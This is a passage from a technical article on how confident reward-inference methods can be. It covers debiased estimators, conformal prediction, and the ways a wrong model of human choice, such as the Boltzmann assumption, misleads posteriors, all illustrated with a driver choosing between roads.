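A flexible model of the choices tends to be slightly biased, because the techniques that prevent overfitting also pull its estimates away from the data. If its estimated probability of a fast trip is 0.70 when the true share is 0.75, the estimated value of the fast road is log 0.70 = −0.357 instead of −0.288. To correct this, van der Laan and colleagues test the model on trips not used to fit it. In this one-step case, the correction is the observed share divided by the predicted one, minus 1, or 0.75/0.70 − 1 = 0.071. Adding it gives −0.285, which removes nearly all the error. Longer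 problems need further terms for errors about the environment and future values. The standard error is calculated from how much the corrected terms vary across people.

Tests of the method used 300 simulated datasets at each size. The first target is the value of a fixed policy, and the second is the value for an agent that chooses again under changed conditions.

| Target and number of trajectories | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Coverage of 95% intervals |
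|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy, 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy, 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Agent that chooses again, 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Agent that chooses again, 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Agent that chooses again, 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

The intervals contained the true value too rarely in the smaller samples and close to 95% of the time in the largest. If the errors are normally distributed, then with 10,000 trajectories, intervals of the correct width around the uncorrected estimates would have contained the true value only about 60% of the time for the first target and 40% for the second.

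The method's main condition is that every available action has a probability above some fixed minimum in every state. Without it, the log of the policy can be minus infinity, and the correction can divide by a number near zero. If a driver takes a mountain pass on one trip in a thousand, evaluating a policy that always takes it gives each such trip a weight of 1,000. If no trips use the ferry, the method can't evaluate a plan that does. Both of the paper's applications to real data remove an option that people had used.

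The first uses 731 illness episodes from a 1987 American survey of medical spending. Each day, an employed person decided whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the effect of banning visits during the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.9, expected discounted visits fall by 0.225 per episode (95% interval 0.198 to 0.251). The estimated policy value rises by 0.383 (interval 0.310 to 0.455).

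Banning the scenic road raises the average of the stable part of our driver's reward by 0.27. It seems odd that the driver gains from losing an option, but this figure leaves out the hidden part of the reward, which varies from day to day. The driver takes the scenic road on days when something makes it attractive. When those occasional attractions are included, the ban lowers the driver's total expected reward by 0.29. A narrow interval around 0.27 would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the ban was good for the driver.

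The intervals also assume a known discount factor, because choices alone don't reveal it. In this application, the discount factor hardly affects the differences between policies, but it does affect the estimated rewards. Those also need an assumption to fix their level, here that working without seeing a doctor has a reward of 0. At the start of an illness, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor is 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.86 with 0.99. The interval for the first estimate is −0.08 to 0.43, well below 0.86. Someone unsure of the discount factor should be much less certain about the rewards than either interval suggests.

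### Comparisons and conformal prediction

Researchers can also compute standard errors for reward models trained on comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward together with parameters for how people's preferences differ. With enough data, the estimates are approximately normally distributed, and the curvature of the likelihood gives a confidence interval for the reward of each answer. Estimating the differences between people adds a term to the variance, so the intervals are wider than they would be if everyone had the same preferences.

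This theory suits models with far fewer parameters than comparisons. Each comparison adds curvature in only one direction, so in a network with 0.6 billion weights, 62,000 comparisons leave at least 99.98% of the directions flat. A developer would again have to restrict the analysis to the last layer or add a prior.

Conformal prediction gives uncertainty intervals without a prior or a correct model. Suppose a reward model predicts the ratings that people give to answers. The developer takes 99 rated answers that the model has not seen, measures its error on each, and finds the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.3, the interval for a new answer's rating is the model's prediction plus or minus 1.3. When the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90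 smallest, which puts the rating inside the interval. A poor model gets wider intervals, but the chance is still 90%.

Conformal prediction requires observations of the quantity it predicts. We can observe people's ratings and choices but not the reward function behind them, so we have no errors in the reward estimate to rank. Conformal prediction can still produce a set of likely choices for our driver. With a 90% coverage target, the set would almost always include both roads, because the driver takes the scenic one on a quarter of trips. Data from more trips would not shrink this set, since it reflects the randomness of the driver's choices and not our uncertainty about the reward.

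The 90% is also an average over ordinary cases, so it has the same weakness as good calibration on ordinary pairs. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 bad answers, the intervals missed the true reward for every bad answer but contained it for all the others. They would be right 99.9% of the time before training and 4% after.

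## What is a posterior worth when the model of the human is wrong?

Conformal prediction is the only method described so far that works without a model of how people choose. The posteriors and point estimates all depend on one, usually the Boltzmann model, and real people depart from it in systematic ways. For example, they put off dull tasks they care about and overestimate their control over chance events. A posterior gives the probability of a reward function assuming that the person chooses as the model describes, so critics can fairly question how useful that probability is when the person doesn't.

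### One assumed number

After three fast trips and one scenic one, hypothesis A had a posterior probability of 88%, assuming β = 1. The likelihood ratio between A and B is $e^{2\beta}$, so the probability falls to 65% with β = 0.3 and rises to 99.8% with β = 3. The trips give little evidence about which β is right. If A is true, this sequence of trips has a probability of 8% with β = 0.3, 11% with β = 1 and 4% with β = 3.

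If the gap between the two rewards can take any value, a wrong β also changes the estimate. The table uses the prior from the first section.

| Assumed β | Probability of A, 3–1 record | Best-fitting gap | 90% credible interval for the gap, 30–10 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 3.66 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.10 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Suppose the fast road now has a toll that costs this driver 1 in the same units. A planner that assumes β = 0.3 will pay it and one that assumes β = 3 will not, and each planner's interval rules out the other's decision.

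More trips would not separate β from the reward, because choices depend only on their product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that assuming the wrong β is the same as rescaling the reward. This error matters when the plan includes a cost known from elsewhere, such as the toll. It also matters if β changes with the driver's tiredness, because no single rescaling can then correct the rewards.

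In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β by simulating four experts, ranging from random to optimal, and running QVIRL on each with all four values of β. With few demonstrations, QVIRL put more probability on the expert's best actions when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. Overall, underestimating β slightly did less harm than overestimating it. This fits the road example, where a lower β keeps the probability of A closer to the prior. The test did not measure whether the intervals contained the true rewards.

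### More data, same mistake

The influence of a prior usually fades as data accumulate, but Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data generally cannot fix a wrong model of how the data arose. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that, under certain conditions, the posterior under such a model concentrates around the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence.

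Their 2012 result, which Jewson summarises, describes the posterior's width. With enough data, the posterior is approximately Gaussian with variance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The peak itself varies from one dataset to the next with variance

$$H^{-1}\,I\,H^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. If the model is right, $I$ equals $H$ and the two variances agree. If it is wrong, they generally differ, and a 90% interval need not contain even the best-fitting wrong answer 90% of the time. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves versions of this result for any model with a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior. Our driver's model meets both conditions.

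Suppose the driver picks a road each Monday and keeps to it until Friday, choosing the fast road in three weeks out of four. Forty trips then contain only eight decisions. The Boltzmann model treats the trips as independent, so it still gives the odds of $e^{20}$ on A from the first section. Treating each week as one decision gives odds of $e^4$, about 55 to one. Here $I$ is five times $H$, so the interval should be $\sqrt5$ times as wide. With many weeks of data, the model's 90% intervals contain the best-fitting gap only 54% of the time, and collecting more weeks does not change that rate.

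The intervals can also be too wide, as when the driver takes the scenic road on exactly every fourth trip and the record varies less than the model predicts. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise concludes that intervals can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

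The posterior may not even converge to the best-fitting answer. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which the true curve was a flat line. Half the points had random noise and the other half lay exactly on the line, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. As the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly, although the flat line had substantial prior weight.

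A Boltzmann model with a single β similarly assumes that people are equally reliable in every situation. Grünwald and van Ommen did not study rewards, and they say more research is needed to determine whether the same thing happens with real data.

### Simulated people with known biases

To measure the damage from a wrong model, researchers need to know the true reward, which nobody can observe in a real person. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose biases they controlled. Each bias changed one part of the Bellman equation. For example, one simulated person overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and another looked only a few steps ahead.

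The experiment used 20 random environments with ten states and 64 candidate reward functions, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The score was the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and kept a uniform prior would score log 64, or 4.16. Observers who treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could score worse than that. In one small grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because the larger one was beyond the person's planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the distant reward was not much larger.

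Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even when the observer had its strength wrong. Observers who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than those who assumed the Boltzmann model. A biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving task with four candidate rewards, a uniform prior scores 1.386. Observing a driver who planned seven steps ahead improved this only to 1.383, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways, and the score improved to 0.690.

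Reward inference methods also commonly assume that the person's policy stays fixed during observation. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning their way around a 5-by-5 grid. There were 25 candidate reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

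An observer who modelled the learning usually did much better, even with the wrong setting for how the person updated their estimates. Watching someone learn can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour once learning has settled. Giles and Chan built four reward functions that produce identical Boltzmann behaviour, as in the previous section. In the clearer of two tests, the observer became almost certain of the true one by watching the person's choices change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the same problem under weaker assumptions about how the person learns.

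### Options the person never considered

A model of the human also has to list what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

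Such a false inference can become very strong. Suppose the ferry has run every day, but the driver has never heard of it. The driver's road trips then give no evidence about the ferry's worth, so the probability that it is worth −1 and not 2 should stay at 50%. A learner that includes the ferry among the driver's options will instead treat every road trip as a refusal. For a type A driver, each trip multiplies the odds of −1 by $e$. Four trips raise its probability from 50% to 98%, and forty trips give odds of more than 10<sup>17</sup> to one.

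Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in grids with patches of lava. Some mistakes about the human's options tended to make the robot overconfident, and others underconfident. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake they tested. The worst results came when the human's real options and the robot's list of them each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only on the robot's list. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, in grids where reaching the goal was worth 2. In one example, the human had to choose between two bad routes through lava and took the slightly better one. This was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the human liked lava and long journeys. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely but wouldn't help with the ferry, where the learner's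 mistake is to include an option the driver never considered.

### When small errors stay small

Any model of people will be somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, so real people are unlikely to behave this way.

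They also proved a reassuring result. Suppose the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ for both the person and the model. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then bounded:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the model's, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

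For our driver, suppose the true gap is 1, we know it lies between −3 and 3, and we assume β = 1 when it is really 1.2. With unlimited trips we would infer a gap of 1.2, a squared error of 0.04. The bound is about 0.2. In longer problems, it can be far too loose to use. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9 and the person's is 0.8, with four actions and rewards up to 1, the theory guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most 40, which rules out very little. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the curvature condition fails. The theorem covers maximum-likelihood estimates, but with enough data the posterior normally concentrates around the same point.

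### Tests with people

Hong and colleagues also collected recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which the players misjudged gravity and often crashed. They trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human. As they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player towards this policy, the error in the inferred landing site fell. The test is possible because the game supplies the true reward, but the "human" is a blend of ten people and may not resemble any of them.

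Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied whether people plan as far ahead as standard IRL assumes. They compared AIRL with a version in which the number of steps people look ahead is limited and depends on the situation. The data came from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway.

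| | Standard AIRL | Limited foresight | Direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, next action predicted correctly | 54.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Crossing, average log-likelihood | −15.67 | −1.58 | −0.95 |
| Motorway, next action predicted correctly | 62.9% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Motorway, average log-likelihood | −4.42 | −1.51 | −0.62 |

All figures are for episodes held back from training. Guessing at random among the five actions would give a log-likelihood of −1.61, so the standard model was confidently wrong about many moves, while the limited-foresight model was slightly better than guessing by this measure.

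The two versions' learned rewards differed much less than their predictions did. The rewards correlated at 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for the motorway, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 between repeated runs of the same version. This is weak evidence that a wrong assumption about planning doesn't always ruin the learned reward. However, nobody knows these people's true rewards, and an error that both versions share would not lower the correlation. Both versions also return a single reward function for each set of data, so the study can't show how a wrong model affects credible intervals.

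### Many annotators modelled as one person

Developers of reward models collect comparisons from many people and usually fit one reward function, as if a single person had made every choice. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer short answers, with a reward gap of 3, and the other half prefer long ones just as strongly. Together they choose the short answer half the time, so the best-fitting gap is 0. After 10,000 comparisons, the 90% posterior interval for the gap is −0.03 to 0.03. The posterior is therefore concentrated near indifference, even though every annotator has a strong preference.

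Differences in how strongly annotators prefer an answer also distort the result. If half the annotators have a reward gap of 2 between two answers and the rest have no preference, 69% of choices go to the favoured answer. The fitted gap is then 0.80, although the average gap is 1.

With only two options, checking the totals cannot reveal the problem, because some reward gap reproduces any split. With more options, the totals sometimes reveal it. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. No set of scores can produce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so a developer who compared these predictions with the data would see the mismatch.

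Otherwise, the developer needs to record who made each choice. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on model misspecification in IRL, make a related point about data that contain one brief snapshot of each person. If a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different voters, two in a hundred may have switched to the candidate, or six may have switched to the candidate and four away. Similarly, people at different stages of the same plan can look like people who want different things.

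Biases that annotators share are harder to detect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β for comparisons that a bias probably affected, instead of using one value for all comparisons. A comparison with a low β has little influence on the learned reward. The method depends on identifying the affected comparisons.

### Inferring the bias as well

The most obvious fix is to put a prior on β. If β is equally likely to be 0.3, 1 or 3 under the prior, the probability of A after four trips is 79%. After forty trips in the same proportions, the posterior probability that β = 1 is 93%. But the trips can identify β only because A and B both set the gap between the roads at 1. If the gap is also unknown, the trips determine only the product of the gap and β, and separating the two depends on the prior.

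Inferring β doesn't help if the person's mistakes aren't random. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and waits until the last one. Their first model assumes that she plans optimally apart from random errors, and it infers how often she errs. After she has waited six days, the posterior gives a very high probability that she doesn't care enough to do the task. When she does it on the ninth day, the model attributes all her behavior to randomness, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to the prior. Their second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which makes immediate costs weigh heavily, and it never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

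Nobody can list every bias, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the person's way of planning from data. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planning method. For example, a person who maximises a reward acts exactly like one who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. Learning the bias gave better rewards than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planner, and this loss outweighed the gain.

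*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) widens the model of the human in another way, by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of separate choices. In its example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Given the rewards, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Under the policy distribution, a person who took route A yesterday is more likely to take it today. In a cooking game, this model predicted people's moves far better than the Boltzmann model, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more data. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in these tests, and only hope that the approach will improve reward inference. A model that allows for habits should also infer less about the reward from repeated choices. If a habit explains four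 identical trips in a row, they provide little more evidence about the reward than one trip does.

### Tempering and checks

A tempered posterior keeps the wrong model but trusts the data less. It raises the likelihood to a power $w$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_w(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(D\mid R)^{w}$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $w = 0$ it is the prior. For the driver who chooses once a week, setting $w = 1/5$ counts each week as one decision and restores the correct odds. Lowering β to 0.3 has the same effect on the odds between A and B as setting $w = 0.3$. But when the gap is unknown, lowering β moves the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to 3.66, while tempering leaves it at 1.10 and widens the interval.

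The right value of $w$ depends on how the model is wrong. Jewson reviews several methods for choosing it, including some that aim for correct coverage in repeated samples, and notes that one number can't in general correct the intervals for every unknown at once. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, learns the power from the data. In their example with 100 data points, it selected about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary Bayes. Inferring the power by Bayes' rule gave far too little correction.

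Tempering with a fixed power can't stop a posterior from converging on the wrong reward. With $w = 1/5$, forty trips by the driver who has never heard of the ferry still give odds of about 3,000 to one that the ferry is worth −1. Only a power that keeps shrinking as the trips accumulate would prevent this, and it would discard nearly all the data.

Researchers can also check whether the model fits the data. If the ferry's reward is −1, the Boltzmann model predicts that a type A driver will take it on 9% of trips. The chance of seeing no ferry trips in forty is then 2.3%, which should make us doubt the model. But if we let the ferry's reward take any value, a reward of −10 fits the record almost perfectly and the check finds no problem. Such checks detect only errors that a change in the reward function cannot hide.

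Long-term plans are a difficult case for the same reason. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on the hundredth day. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. Some mistakes are easier to catch. Freedman and colleagues note that when a person does something a robot's model ruled out, the robot can immediately detect that its list of the person's options is wrong, and should fall back on safe behaviour.

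### A false posterior or a bare estimate

Some readers may conclude that a single reward function is less misleading than a precise interval from a false model. The interval can do harm because people and algorithms act on it. A robot that follows the value-at-risk rule from Brown, Cui and Niekum at the 95% level would stop asking about the ferry after three trips, when the probability that the driver would like it falls to 4.7%. An engineer who would add a safety margin to a single estimate might leave it out when the method already reports an interval.

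But the point estimate uses the same β and the same list of options. A maximum-likelihood method would set the ferry's reward to −1 after the first trip and would never trigger a question. None of these experiments tested whether engineers treat point estimates more cautiously.

A point estimate omits the most when data are scarce, which is also when the posterior's width is least misleading. If we assume β = 1 when it is 1.2 and the true gap is 1, our estimate of the gap will be off by 0.2 once we have enough data. After four trips, the 90% interval is about 3.1 wide, so this error hardly matters and the interval conveys most of what we don't know. After 40,000 trips, the interval is about 0.04 wide and falls far from the true gap.

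In experiments by Chan and colleagues, the prior sometimes beat the posterior from the wrong model, which makes the prior a third option. A learner that keeps a distribution can also choose to move only part of the way from the prior, by tempering or by averaging over several models of the person. It can also report how much its answer depends on the model. In the road example, A is more probable than B for every positive β, but its probability ranges from 65% to 99.8% across the three values we tried.
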